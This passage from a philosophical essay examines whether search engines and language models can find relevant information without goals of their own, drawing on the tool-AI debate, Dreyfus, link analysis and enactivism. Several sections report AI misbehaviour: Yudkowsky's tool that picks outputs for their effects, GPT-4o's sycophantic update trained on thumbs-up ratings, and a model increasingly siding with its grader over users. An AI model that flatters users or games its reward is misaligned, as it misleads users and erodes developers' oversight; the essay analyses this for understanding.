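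The other objection was that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to add a "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone manages to connect the two, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, and many language-model systems plan and carry out their own searches, so he underestimated the temptation. Still, if a tool needs an extra program to become an agent, the two are different. Tallinn's objection is a good reason to doubt that people will leave powerful tools as they are, but Step 2 doesn't assume that they will.

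Much of this debate was about safety, where "tool" has since taken on a looser meaning. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* uses "Tool AI" for systems that people can control, and counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, among the least problematic systems. But AlphaGo chooses each move for its effect on the chance of winning, so it pursues an outcome, though only within the game. A system can therefore be easy to control without being goal-free in the sense that step 2 requires.

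### Doubts about the inside of a tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute Karnofsky had criticised, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He thought the proposal sounded simple only because it was in English. No program can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so it has to use shortcuts, and its recommendations will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule.

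Reporting the best action is also harder than it looks. If someone asks why a chess program recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible games, so a useful tool would have to pick an explanation that a person could follow. One natural way is to predict what the person will believe after reading each candidate explanation and choose the one that leaves them with the most accurate beliefs, but a program that does this is selecting its outputs for their effects.

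Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true. The program could give this answer without wishing the patient any harm, if its scoring rule took the patient's reaction into account and left out something important.

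In a follow-up, Karnofsky proposed a way around this using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed procedure that did not maximise anything. People would then examine the policy before carrying out any of it. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes its predictions by combining an enormous number of programs, and that nobody would know what the contents of those programs represented, so the fixed procedure would have nothing intelligible to print.

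In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful enough search for a solution may find ones its designers never intended. In one of his examples, a program was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, by repeatedly varying circuit designs and keeping the best ones. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom also worried that a sophisticated search might have to manage itself, by deciding what to explore first or how to get more computing power, and that the tool would then start to behave like an agent. He added that an explicit agent can be the more transparent design, because if its values are separate from its beliefs, people know where to look for them.

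### The same doubts about an ordinary ranker

An ordinary ranker avoids most of these problems because it only orders pages that already exist. It can put the page about worn valve seats first or fifth, but it can't write a better page or send someone to look at the tap. There may be billions of pages to choose from, but none of them is a plan for the ranker to carry out.

A search engine uses shortcuts, such as skipping pages without the query's words, but these make its results worse without making them more purposeful. It usually reports each result as a title and a short extract in a fixed format, much as Karnofsky suggested for AIXI. Choosing an extract because it contains the query's words doesn't require predicting what the searcher will believe after reading it.

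Tallinn proposed testing systems that seem safe by asking them a very hard question, such as whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He assumed that the system would prefer a future in which it had found the answer, and asked what would stop it from doing damage while looking for it. A search engine shows no sign of this preference. It returns pages about the question in the usual fraction of a second and then stops, even if none of them contains the answer.

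Bostrom's concern applies better to training. A training program searches through possible settings of a neural network and keeps changes that improve the score, whatever the reason. If searchers in the training data clicked more often on long pages, the network could learn to favour length. That would be an unintended solution in Bostrom's sense, but the resulting ranker would still have no plan to get more clicks.

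He is also right that a system without goals may be hard to inspect. The 1998 version of Google had a debug mode that showed the numbers behind each ranking. But the numbers in an embedding have no labels, and nobody can tell from them why one page ranked above another.

Explanations become a more serious problem when a search engine writes its own answer above the list of results, as many now do. The program then chooses among an enormous number of possible sentences. If its designers trained it on how people reacted to earlier answers, it may choose sentences partly for the reaction they get.

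Rankers that learn from clicks raise a similar difficulty. The probability that someone will click on a page if it appears in the results is a prediction about the effect of showing it, whereas the probability that the page is relevant to a need doesn't depend on whether anyone sees it. A program that sorts pages by their probability of being clicked selects its outputs for an effect, although the effect is small and immediate and the program can't do anything else to produce it.

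How far this applies to real engines depends on how they use clicks. Google discounts clicks when the user quickly returns to the results, which makes sense if clicks are evidence of relevance. An engine built only to collect clicks would have no reason to discount them.

### What the company wants

A critic might accept all this but object that the ranking function is the wrong thing to examine, because people use it only as part of a service. The company that runs the service collects clicks, tests changes, retrains its models and keeps what works. The whole service resembles a thermostat with a huge range of actions, and the company decides which measure it should keep high.

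Before they founded their own company, Brin and Page predicted in an appendix to their 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and away from the needs of consumers. When someone searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which PageRank ranked highly because of the links to it. They pointed out that a company that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

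Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page to people who searched for its name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that query. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the revenue. Another engine, OpenText, was reported to be selling the top places in its results, and the uproar ended its business. Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as a small bonus for the pages of friendly companies, because it would be hard to detect.

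A ranker can have no goals and still be biased in favour of someone other than the searcher. Suppose an independent repair guide scores 0.80 for the query about the tap, and a page from a plumbing firm that the search company favours scores 0.78. Adding a bonus of 0.03 to the firm's score puts its page first. The ranking function still only adds up numbers and sorts them, so it has no more of a goal than it did before.

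The risk of losing users to competitors may not keep such bias in check. In its August 2024 ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found evidence that this risk put little pressure on Google. An internal Google study had found that the company could reduce the quality of its search product without losing revenue. According to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Jenner & Block, Google also admitted that it changes its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere.

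The court used this finding as evidence of monopoly power. The finding concerns what Google could do and does not establish that Google made its results worse. But it weakens the idea that a search engine is competent because someone will suffer if it fails. If the study was right, even Google would have lost little revenue from somewhat worse results, at least over the period the study covered.

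The company's purpose does not make step 2 false. If everyone at the company stopped work tonight but left the machines running, a householder could still type "tap still drips after new washer" tomorrow and get the page about valve seats. The engine would get worse as new pages gradually went missing from the index and spammers learned to exploit the ranking. The company's goals explain how the engine became good and why it stays good, but they affect the calculation that answers tomorrow's query only through the weights and code that people have already chosen.

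Because of this objection, a defender of step 2 has to limit the claim "search engines have no goals" to the ranking program. The claim is false of the service that people use.

### Attention and approval in place of need

The function a system optimises matters most when there is no query. A searcher who types "valve seat" and gets celebrity news can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone scrolling a social media feed hasn't asked for anything in particular, so what appears depends largely on what the company chose to optimise. Companies often optimise for engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares.

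Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preregistered study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to people on the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected, so for such posts the engagement score was a poor guide even to what users said they liked.

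The researchers also tested ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have favoured posts that agreed with what users already believed. They therefore argued for balancing engagement with stated preferences.

Such a balance requires a decision that the posts themselves can't settle. Suppose an insult aimed at a rival party scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for stated preference, while a clear explanation of a new tax scores 0.4 and 0.8. If engagement has weight w and stated preference has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are:

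- insult: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- explanation: 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

The insult comes first when w is greater than 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. A designer who raises w from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses the order, although neither the posts nor the readers have changed.

OpenAI made such a change on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

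During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

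The tests before the release also depended on users' approval. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that the company went ahead because users had responded well to it in trials against the older version. The update was not a controlled experiment on the thumbs-up signal, so OpenAI's diagnosis could be incomplete. Even so, the company had good reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation.

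A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer shortly after reading it. The patient who believed in the herbal drops would probably have given a thumbs-up to an assistant that recommended a dose, even though the drops would not have improved the patient's health.

The episode also shows that training can produce flattery that no person or machine planned, if people's reactions decide which answers score well. Karnofsky's argument that a tool wants nothing, and so gives us no reason to expect manipulation, does not account for this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as one of OpenAI's models went through more reinforcement learning, it increasingly sided with what it believed its grader wanted over what users or developers wanted.

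### What "goal-free" can mean for search engines

A search engine has a purpose given by its designers, it usually has an optimised function, and every query gives it a target. It lacks goals only in the sense that its ranking program does not choose results to bring about some further state of the world. Rankers that sort purely by predicted clicks are a borderline case. Engagement feeds come closer to having goals, particularly if they choose posts to keep someone scrolling. A system that plans its own searches needs separate treatment.

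Nothing matters to the ranking program. Missing a document or returning a wrong answer can harm the searcher, but it doesn't make the program worse off. Engineers may later change the program's weights in response, but they do so because the mistake matters to them or their employer.

Step 2 is therefore true of the ranking program, if "goal" is read fairly narrowly. Step 3 then has to be about the same program. A defender can't cite the ranking program to show a lack of goals and then cite the whole company, with its engineers, raters and constant experiments, to show competence.

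## Whether search engines only reuse human judgments of relevance

Step 3 of the argument is that if a ranking program has no concerns and still finds relevant pages, then competence about relevance doesn't require concerns of one's own. A critic can reply that the program gets its competence from people, who do have concerns. The dispute is easiest to follow through Dreyfus (2009), who reprinted in *On the Internet* his earlier case that web search would not work because computers have no bodies, and then explained why it had worked after all.

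### Why Dreyfus expected search to fail

The book's first edition appeared in 2001, but Dreyfus finished it in 1999, when the web had over a billion pages and was growing by at least a million a day. He contrasted the web with a library, where someone who understands both the subject and the readers has worked out a classification. On the web, anyone can link any page to any other for any reason. A reader who wants to know about tortoises may click on "Tortoises – compared to hares" and end up reading about Zeno's paradox. To a computer all links are alike, so he thought a search engine could only compile statistics about symbols whose meaning it couldn't access.

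He also drew on David Blair, one of the two researchers who tested STAIRS. Blair distinguished looking up data, such as a phone number, from looking for documents, such as a report on investment prospects in central Europe. A phone number is either right or wrong, but a report can be more or less useful. Finding a good report also gets much harder as the collection grows, while a bigger phone directory is not much harder to search.

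Some researchers hoped to solve the problem by giving computers common sense. Douglas Lenat had spent 15 years and at least $15 million on CYC, a database of facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. One example was that when George Washington was in the Capitol, his left foot was there too. In a demonstration with 20 photographs, the request "Someone relaxing" returned a picture of three men in beachwear holding surfboards. CYC found it through attributes that people had already entered for the picture.

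Dreyfus objected that people don't store facts like these. They can imagine doing push-ups, so they know that push-ups aren't relaxing, whereas CYC needs a programmer to label the picture as showing effort. CYC could not work out whether someone can chew gum and whistle at the same time, even if it held many facts about chewing and whistling. A person would have to imagine trying it with their own mouth and type in the answer. People can produce endless facts like this just by having bodies, so he saw no hope of writing them all down.

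He wrote that researchers generally agreed that the search engines of the time had about a 10% chance of retrieving a useful document for a given query. He added that the engines could find at most 2% of the relevant sites.

Don Swanson, who had connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, made the general claim. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Swanson held that fully automatic retrieval could never be consistently effective, because judging relevance requires an understanding of ourselves, of our world and of our reasons for searching. He could hardly imagine a machine acquiring such self-knowledge, being given it, or judging relevance without it.

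Each of these possibilities would need its own argument. Showing that a machine cannot know who we are does not show that it needs to. Swanson's own work on fish oil suggests why the difference matters, because he drew the link from published articles whose authors had not noticed it.

### What changed his mind

In the second edition, Dreyfus cut most of the gloomy predictions and wrote that pessimism had turned to optimism "overnight" when Google arrived. Google's program used evidence of what people found important, but it still worked on symbols, and Dreyfus did not conclude that computers had learned to recognise meaning. The size of the web, which had looked like the main obstacle, became an advantage because more pages meant more evidence.

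He describes Google's method as using data on which sites people clicked when looking for information, and he mistakenly identifies this method with PageRank. PageRank uses the links that authors put on their pages, not searchers' clicks. Google does use clicks in other parts of its ranking, as the antitrust case revealed. The mistake does little to weaken his explanation, since links and clicks both come from human choices.

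Google's success counts against his 10% figure, because people could tell that they were getting useful pages far more often than that. It doesn't show whether his 2% figure was wrong, because people could not tell what share of the relevant sites engines were finding, just as the lawyers using STAIRS could not see what they had missed. Most people searching the web did not need to know, since one good page is enough for someone with a dripping tap, so the 2% figure was never good evidence that ordinary searches would fail.

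Dreyfus withdrew the forecast but kept the premise behind it. In the introduction to the second edition, he still says that people who gave up their bodies for a life online would largely lose their sense of relevance. This is consistent if relevance still requires a body but a search engine can rely on the bodies of searchers and authors.

The revision makes the theory harder to test. In 1999 the theory implied that search engines would fail, and they did not. After the revision, either outcome would confirm it, since machines could fail because they lack a sense of relevance or succeed because they borrow one from people. A defender can make the theory more testable by saying when borrowing should fail. The natural case is a search for which nobody has left useful evidence, such as the one by the student of concept formation who needed writings about chimpanzees.

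### Who does the judging

Five years before the second edition, Stoner (2004) explained in *In Defense of Hyperlinks* how search engines could succeed. Stoner pointed out that not everything on the web is linked to everything else, as the first edition had claimed, even though it could be. People who understand the pages decide which links to make, so a missing link can be as informative as an existing one. A search engine can "piggyback" on these decisions without understanding the pages itself.

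Google treated links as votes for a page's quality. Stoner proposed using them to judge relevance as well, by looking for groups of pages that link to one another. Kleinberg's method already used links in a similar way. For example, an enthusiast might write a guide to Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*, without mentioning the show. Fans will link to it, so an engine could return it for a query about *Star Trek* languages. Someone else might write that they hate *Star Trek* because fans rarely update the news on their sites, which makes reliable information impossible to find. That page contains all the words of a search for "Star Trek news information", but no fan site links to it and it links to none, so the engine could leave it out.

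Stoner also thought libraries had a worse problem than the web. A classification works well for someone who wants books about breast cancer, but not for someone who wants novels with a character who has it. Arthur Miller's play *The Crucible* is about Puritans in 1692 and American politics in the 1950s. Librarians can file it under both, but if they filed every book under everything it might be relevant to, each heading would contain most of the library. A search engine doesn't have to choose the headings in advance, which gives some support to the part of step 1 about needs nobody listed.

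He was too optimistic about spam. He reasoned that no honest author would link to a spam page, so such pages would form isolated groups that engines could ignore. But Caufield (2006), in *The Myth of Automated Meaning*, reports that bloggers had learned to promote a page by getting many blogs to link to it. Google adjusted its ranking, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Caufield argued that search engines only gather what people have already produced. He mainly opposed the belief that algorithms create the recommendations that engines present, which he called the myth of automated meaning. PageRank gave extra weight to a link from Yahoo's home page, at a time when Yahoo employed editors to choose sites. Google and several other engines also used the Open Directory Project, a catalogue compiled by volunteers. In 2002 Monika Henzinger, Google's director of research, said that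 its crawlers generally began from a set of pages "that we know and trust". Caufield suspected that libraries' web pages were another important source, and perhaps even librarians' searches at busy reference desks, but admitted that the companies' secrecy made this impossible to check.

His evidence that engines depend on people is strong, but "gather" makes their contribution sound smaller than it is. Suppose 100 authors each link to one of ten pages about valve seats, and only one of these pages is good. The authors are poor judges. Each has a 30% chance of picking the good page and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. On average:

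- the good page gets 100 × 0.3 = 30 links
- each of the others gets 100 × 0.7 / 9 ≈ 8 links

A program that counts links will almost certainly rank the good page first, even though each author was more likely to be wrong than right. Nobody had made a judgment that reliable, so the program could not have simply collected one.

The program still depends on the authors choosing better than chance. If they all chose at random, each page would get about ten links and the count would be useless. Their mistakes also have to be independent. If 60 of them copied someone who had picked a bad page, that page would get at least 60 links, while the other 40 authors would give the good page about 12.

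Heintz (2006), in *Web Search engines and distributed assessment systems*, describes this better than either "creating" or "gathering" does. He compares a search to asking the way in an unfamiliar town. Some passers-by know the area, some don't, and some wrongly think they do. You can't check their directions without walking the route, which is the work you wanted to avoid, so you judge the person instead, perhaps by avoiding anyone who looks like a tourist. On the web, authors make these judgments when they decide what to link to, and an engine compiles them into a ranking. Heintz treats the authors and the engine as one system, just as Edwin Hutchins had treated a navy ship's crew and instruments as one system for working out its course.

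This could be a problem for step 3. If the whole system, rather than the search engine alone, finds relevant pages, then the competent system includes millions of people with concerns, and the search engine is no longer a counterexample to Dreyfus and Haugeland.

But Heintz also compares search engines to the ways scientists decide what to read, such as by looking at citations and the reputations of journals. These scientists rely on thousands of other people's judgments, and we still call them good or bad at finding relevant work. Relying on others doesn't transfer all of one's competence to them. The engine turns scattered evidence into a ranking for a query that none of the authors had in mind, and a defender of step 3 should claim competence only at that part of the job.

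Heintz acknowledges that even this part has a limit, because much of a document's value depends on the reader's situation and background, and a query expresses only some of this. Compiling other people's assessments works to the extent that what was worthwhile for them is also worthwhile for the person searching.

### Clark and the charge of circularity

Clark wanted to use link analysis to explain something about the brain. He divided Fodor's problem into two steps, finding the right part of what one knows and then weighing it. For example, someone who seems to see a pink elephant hovering over the mantelpiece should not simply believe it. If they see one every New Year, and more vividly the more champagne they drink, they need to recall that, but nothing about elephants or mantelpieces leads directly to it.

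Kleinberg's method could find relevant pages without reading their text. For test queries such as "censorship" and "search engines", almost none of its top pages had appeared in the results of the text search it started from. The one exception was a site for a book by Bill Gates, which AltaVista had ranked 123rd for the query "Gates". When the method started from Honda's home page, it found Toyota, Ford and BMW, although rival carmakers avoid linking to one another and their pages had few words in common.

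Clark suggested that a brain might do something similar:

1. An input activates whatever stored knowledge it happens to resemble.
2. Connections lead from there to knowledge that the input did not activate.
3. The pattern of connections picks out the most central items, and these form a temporary group.
4. The brain weighs the evidence within this group and ignores the rest of what it knows.

The philosopher Paul Churchland had argued that neural networks need no such procedure, because a signal spreading through them reaches the relevant knowledge automatically. Clark replied that an incoming signal doesn't reach the whole brain, so something has to route it. He left open whether neurons could detect a large pattern of connections when each responds only to its neighbours. His proposal is a possible mechanism, but he had no direct evidence that brains use it.

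He also raised an objection to it. People made the links on the web, and they already had a sense of relevance. If the method only works on the products of minds that have solved Fodor's problem, it cannot explain how minds solve that problem.

He answered that nobody designed the pattern of links or even saw the whole of it. Thousands of authors, each with their own project, linked to whatever was useful to them, and hubs and authorities emerged from these local choices. Connections in the brain could likewise form through local processes, without an inner overseer who already knows what is relevant to what.

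The answer removes the need for a central judge but still depends on individual judges. An author who links a page about worn valve seats to one about grinding tools has understood both pages and picked out one connection from everything they know. The choice is local, since it concerns only two pages, but it is still a complete example of the ability Fodor wanted explained.

This objection applies less to the brain than to the web, because a single connection between neurons needs no understanding. It might grow stronger merely because two groups of neurons are often active at the same time. But each link on the web contains a human judgment and the connections in the brain would not, so the success of Kleinberg's method on the web is weak evidence that it would work in the brain. The example of the 100 authors suggests that the connections would have to be at least somewhat better than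 chance at indicating what is relevant, and Clark doesn't show that they are.

They might well be, since things that occur together in an animal's life are often relevant to each other. But what an animal encounters depends on where it goes and what it pays attention to, and both depend partly on what it needs. Someone in Dreyfus's position could say that the animal's history therefore already reflects its concerns.

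Circularity is a serious problem for Clark because he was trying to explain where a sense of relevance comes from. Step 3 is the claim that a system can be competent without having concerns of its own, not an explanation of where a sense of relevance comes from. Reusing the judgments of people who have concerns is one way a system could be competent without them.

### Three ways of depending on people

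The claim that engines merely reuse human judgments can mean several things, and the evidence for them is quite different:

- **Origin:** the data from which engines get their sense of what is relevant came from people.
- **Supply:** these data must keep coming from people.
- **Standard:** nothing is relevant except to someone with concerns.

The claim about origin is true of every engine described so far. Authors supplied the words and links, searchers the clicks, and paid raters the scores. Even the language model that wrote training questions for *ReasonIR* learned from human writing.

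Where an ability came from doesn't determine what it can now do. If an apprentice plumber learns from a teacher which symptoms matter, then correctly diagnoses a tap the teacher never saw, it would be odd to say that the apprentice had only reused the teacher's judgments. Similarly, people supplied all the examples that embedding models learned from, but the models do more than reuse those judgments when they find good pages for queries that no one has typed before. They do much worse when a question and its answer have no obvious connection.

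The claim that search engines need a continuing supply of human judgments is partly true. Google keeps 13 months of click data, which it probably wouldn't do if old judgments were enough. Caufield feared that search engines would destroy this supply, because people who use them have no reason to visit or fund the directories and libraries they draw on. He wrote that a machine that aggregates meaning "will never replace a meaning-creating human". He was right about the directories: Yahoo closed its directory in 2014, and the Open Directory Project shut down in 2017. Search engines continued without them, largely by using more evidence from other people, particularly clicks.

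If all new links, clicks and ratings stopped tonight while crawlers kept collecting new pages, the old data would still work for searches about dripping taps until manufacturers changed the design. For "us open", an engine would no longer have clicks showing when searchers switched from golf to tennis, but it could get the dates of both tournaments from the news, so it would need new information about the world but not new judgments of relevance. If householders came to prefer videos to written instructions, the engine could get that information only from them. Engines most need a continuing supply of human judgments where people's wants change. An experiment could measure this need by freezing an engine's human feedback and testing the results on new searchers each month.

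No such experiment could test the claim about the standard, because scoring the results already assumes that somebody has a need. The evidence for the claim is a thought experiment. If there were an engine and a collection of pages but no one needed anything, it's hard to see what could make one page more relevant than another. Patrick Wilson defined relevance as depending on a person's need, and nothing about search engines counts against the claim.

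It doesn't refute step 3 either. A drug can be a cure only for creatures that can be ill, but it doesn't have to be capable of illness itself. In the same way, relevance may exist only for beings with concerns, but a program without concerns could still find what is relevant to them. Step 3 would be false only if finding what is relevant also required having concerns.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) uses a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs to argue that even a conscious language model would not necessarily mean anything by its words. If that is right, making an engine conscious would not be enough to make it a source of standards. But this conclusion, too, is about what a system's outputs mean to the system, and the householder only needs the engine to return the right page.

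### The case from living things

A stronger objection comes from enactivism, the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, argue that every organism has to solve the relevance problem and that no algorithm can. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where most problems are not and there is no complete list of what might matter.

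Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a large world, so before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to work out which features of its situation matter.
2. What matters to an organism depends on its goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them.
3. An organism has goals of its own because it must constantly produce and repair its own parts or die.
4. An algorithm has only the purposes that people gave it, and it operates in a small world whose terms a programmer fixed, directly or indirectly.
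5. So algorithms cannot solve the relevance problem, and in fact "never even encounter it".

Their example of step 2 is water. To a microscopic paramecium, which has to drill its way through, water is as thick as syrup. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness, and its shape and flippers suit a thin, flowing liquid. Which properties of water are relevant depends on both the water and the organism's size and activity.

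Jaeger and colleagues add that any attempt to automate the selection leads to a regress. A program that searches for a solution needs a limited range of possibilities to search. Choosing that range is a further problem, which needs a range of its own, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, since the program must first recognise which rule suits the situation. Relevant things also share no property by which a program could identify them.

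The most direct reply is that the argument concerns what is relevant to the being itself, while a search engine has to find what is relevant to someone else. According to the article, a being that wants nothing "cannot realize what is relevant for you", where "you" is that same being. This seems correct, almost by definition. But the person with the dripping tap already has a goal. Jaeger and colleagues allow that programs can mimic parts of what organisms do. If a search engine's mimicry reliably puts the page about valve seats first, it has all the competence that step 3 requires.

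They could answer that mimicry will fail in situations outside the terms the programmer fixed. This is a reasonable prediction, but a system that fails there could still be competent within those terms.

The regress is also less damaging than it looks. Organisms would face it too if they had to choose how to frame each problem before they could begin. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms escape it because the process that identifies what matters to them is not an algorithm, but a system can also escape it by having dispositions that it never chose. BM25 considers the words in the query because its designers built it that way, and a bacterium responds to sugar without deciding to. An enactivist can point out that the bacterium keeps rebuilding the machinery behind its response, and would die if it stopped. This difference is important, but the enactivist still needs an argument that connects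 it with finding the right page.

Jaeger and colleagues also draw on Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why we should expect the large world to be completely formalised if mathematics can't be. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, replies to older arguments that used the theorems to claim that minds are not computers. Even if those arguments succeeded, they would show only that *some* human abilities are beyond a computer. Jaeger and colleagues likewise conclude that no algorithm captures relevance completely. But people don't either, as the cook who forgot about the shortage of good veal shows, so this limit can't be what separates organisms from programs.

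Samuels does, however, regard the relevance problem as one of the few objections that worry people who model the mind as a computer.

Jaeger (2023) predicted from similar premises that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce true artificial general intelligence "beyond mere mimicry". The qualification about mimicry makes it hard to say what a machine could do to refute this forecast. The 1999 forecast about search was better in this respect because it was testable, and it turned out to be wrong. Not everyone who starts from the biology of relevance draws such a negative conclusion. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, a conference abstract that builds on Vervaeke's work, predicts that its account will help develop "enactive AI".

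### What language models add to the dispute

Language models are a better test of Dreyfus's argument about bodies than search engines were. A current model can say that push-ups are not relaxing and explain why it is difficult to whistle with gum in your mouth. No programmer had to enter these facts. People have written so much about what they do that a model without a body can learn a great deal about having one.

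*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing? (2025)* accepts that models have a vast store of commonsense causal knowledge, but argues that none of it is grounded in experience. It calls them "stochastic engines rather than abductive ones". Abduction is reasoning to the best explanation, as when someone finds the phone off the hook and concludes that the neighbour's cat has been in again. Fodor thought no one could explain this kind of reasoning.

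According to the same work, as models improve, their explanations become harder to distinguish from human ones. If so, the difference between real and apparent abduction lies in how a model arrives at its explanation. That matters to anyone who wants to understand the mind, as Fodor did. But step 3 is about performance, and by that standard a model that regularly mentions the cat has found the relevant fact, whatever process it used.

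Performance is uneven, however. *ProRAC (2025)* tested models on problems about the effects of actions and traced several kinds of error to classic difficulties in artificial intelligence. Models sometimes lost track of what an action left unchanged, which is the frame problem in its narrow sense. They also overlooked indirect effects, much as Dennett's robot R1 failed to infer that the bomb would come out with the wagon. Sometimes they ignored conditions an action required, even when the problem description stated them.

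These failures are real, but a lack of concerns is not the obvious explanation. DeepSeek-V3 did consistently well on all three benchmarks in the study, and it had no more at stake than the models that did worse. People make the same mistakes when following a long description of objects and actions. More capable models have appeared since, so the errors of late 2025 are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

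Tests of this kind also leave out part of the relevance problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems (2025)* restates the frame problem as a written prompt. Someone who writes a prompt about a robot, a battery and a bomb has already left out nearly everything irrelevant, much as a person who types "banana" and "mandolin" does some of the selection for a search engine. The model still has to identify how the remaining facts bear on each other.

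A model can also have plenty of relevant knowledge and still write something hardly worth reading. *Saying More Than They Know (2026)* applies Sperber and Wilson's theory to a sentence from a model's policy report. The sentence lists six areas in which people use algorithms, from hiring to educational assessment, and contains many adjectives. The reader has to work through all of this to reach a point they already accepted, that algorithms raise questions about equity.

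People who write policy reports have time of their own to lose, yet they still write sentences that waste readers' time. An enactivist might say that the model writes such sentences because it has no time of its own to lose, but that wouldn't explain why people write them. According to the study, a computer can also measure the gap between how long a sentence takes to read and how much it conveys. If that works, engineers could train a model to avoid empty sentences without making anything matter to it.

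Swanson thought a machine could neither acquire nor be given the knowledge of who we are, what kind of world we live in, and why we want what we seek. Language models have been given much of the first two as text, but general knowledge of people only partly explains why a particular person wants something. From it, a model can infer that most people who ask about a dripping tap want to stop the drip, but not that a particular tenant's lease forbids touching the plumbing. The tenant has to provide that information, or the system has to find it.

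## Open-ended problems and the limits of the search model

According to step 4, what holds for search also holds for open-ended problems, where nobody can say before the work starts what would count as a solution, or as relevant. But search engines do well partly because of the conditions in which people normally use them. Three of these are particularly important:

1. The need exists before the search. The tap was dripping before the householder typed anything, and the aim throughout is to stop the drip.
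2. The user can recognise a good result. The householder had never heard of a valve seat, but could follow the page about it and would soon know whether the repair had worked.
3. Many similar searches supply feedback. Other people with dripping taps have already clicked on some pages and quickly left others.

Search can still work without one of these. BM25, for example, ranks pages without using clicks. But if an open-ended problem lacks all three, the success of search engines is weak evidence about it.

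### When the need changes

Information scientists took the first condition for granted for decades. *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (Bates, 1989) describes the standard model of the time, in which a user submits one query and the system matches it against a collection and returns one set of results. Gerard Salton had built a system in the 1960s that improved the query after users marked some results as relevant, but he still assumed in his experiments that the need behind the query stayed the same, so they did not allow for a user who read a few documents and then asked a different question.

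Bates argued that in real searches, people often start from a single reference or one part of a topic, and what they read changes their idea of what they are looking for. She called this an evolving search. People also pick up useful items one at a time. She compared this to picking huckleberries, which don't come in bunches, and called it berrypicking.

Suppose the householder reads on the page about valve seats that limescale can damage them, and starts to wonder about buying a water softener. A page comparing softeners is now relevant, though an assessor working from "tap still drips after new washer" would have marked it irrelevant. The first search succeeded, and it also changed what the householder needed from the next one.

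People also change their methods as they search. Bates lists six common ones: following footnotes back to earlier works, using a citation index to find later ones, reading through the back issues of a journal, browsing nearby shelves, searching by subject, and looking up an author's other publications. Only the subject search fits the standard model. Someone who follows a footnote doesn't have to describe their need, because another author has already judged the work relevant to a similar need.

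Carol Kuhlthau, who studied how students research their assignments, divided the process into six stages: starting the task, choosing a topic, exploring it, forming a focus, collecting information and presenting the result. She considered forming a focus the most important stage. Before they have a focus, people feel uncertain, want general information and can't say precisely what they need. Afterwards they want more specific information and can more easily reject what doesn't help.

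Hakala and Vakkari (1999), in *Relevanssikriteerien muutokset ja ongelman jäsentyminen tehtäväprosessissa*, looked for these changes in 11 students who spent a term preparing research proposals for their master's theses. Each student searched a library and information science database at the beginning, middle and end of the term. They thought aloud as they searched, then judged the references they found and explained their reasons.

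| | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| References judged | 221 | 206 | 173 |
| Highly relevant | 23% | 11% | 13% |
| Partly relevant | 16% | 16% | 24% |
| Irrelevant | 61% | 73% | 63% |

Early on, the students wanted general background and theory. By the end they mostly rejected general material and wanted specific findings and research methods. The reasons they gave changed much less. Being on topic accounted for more than 40% of the reasons in every round, but Hakala and Vakkari concluded that what the students meant by it changed between stages.

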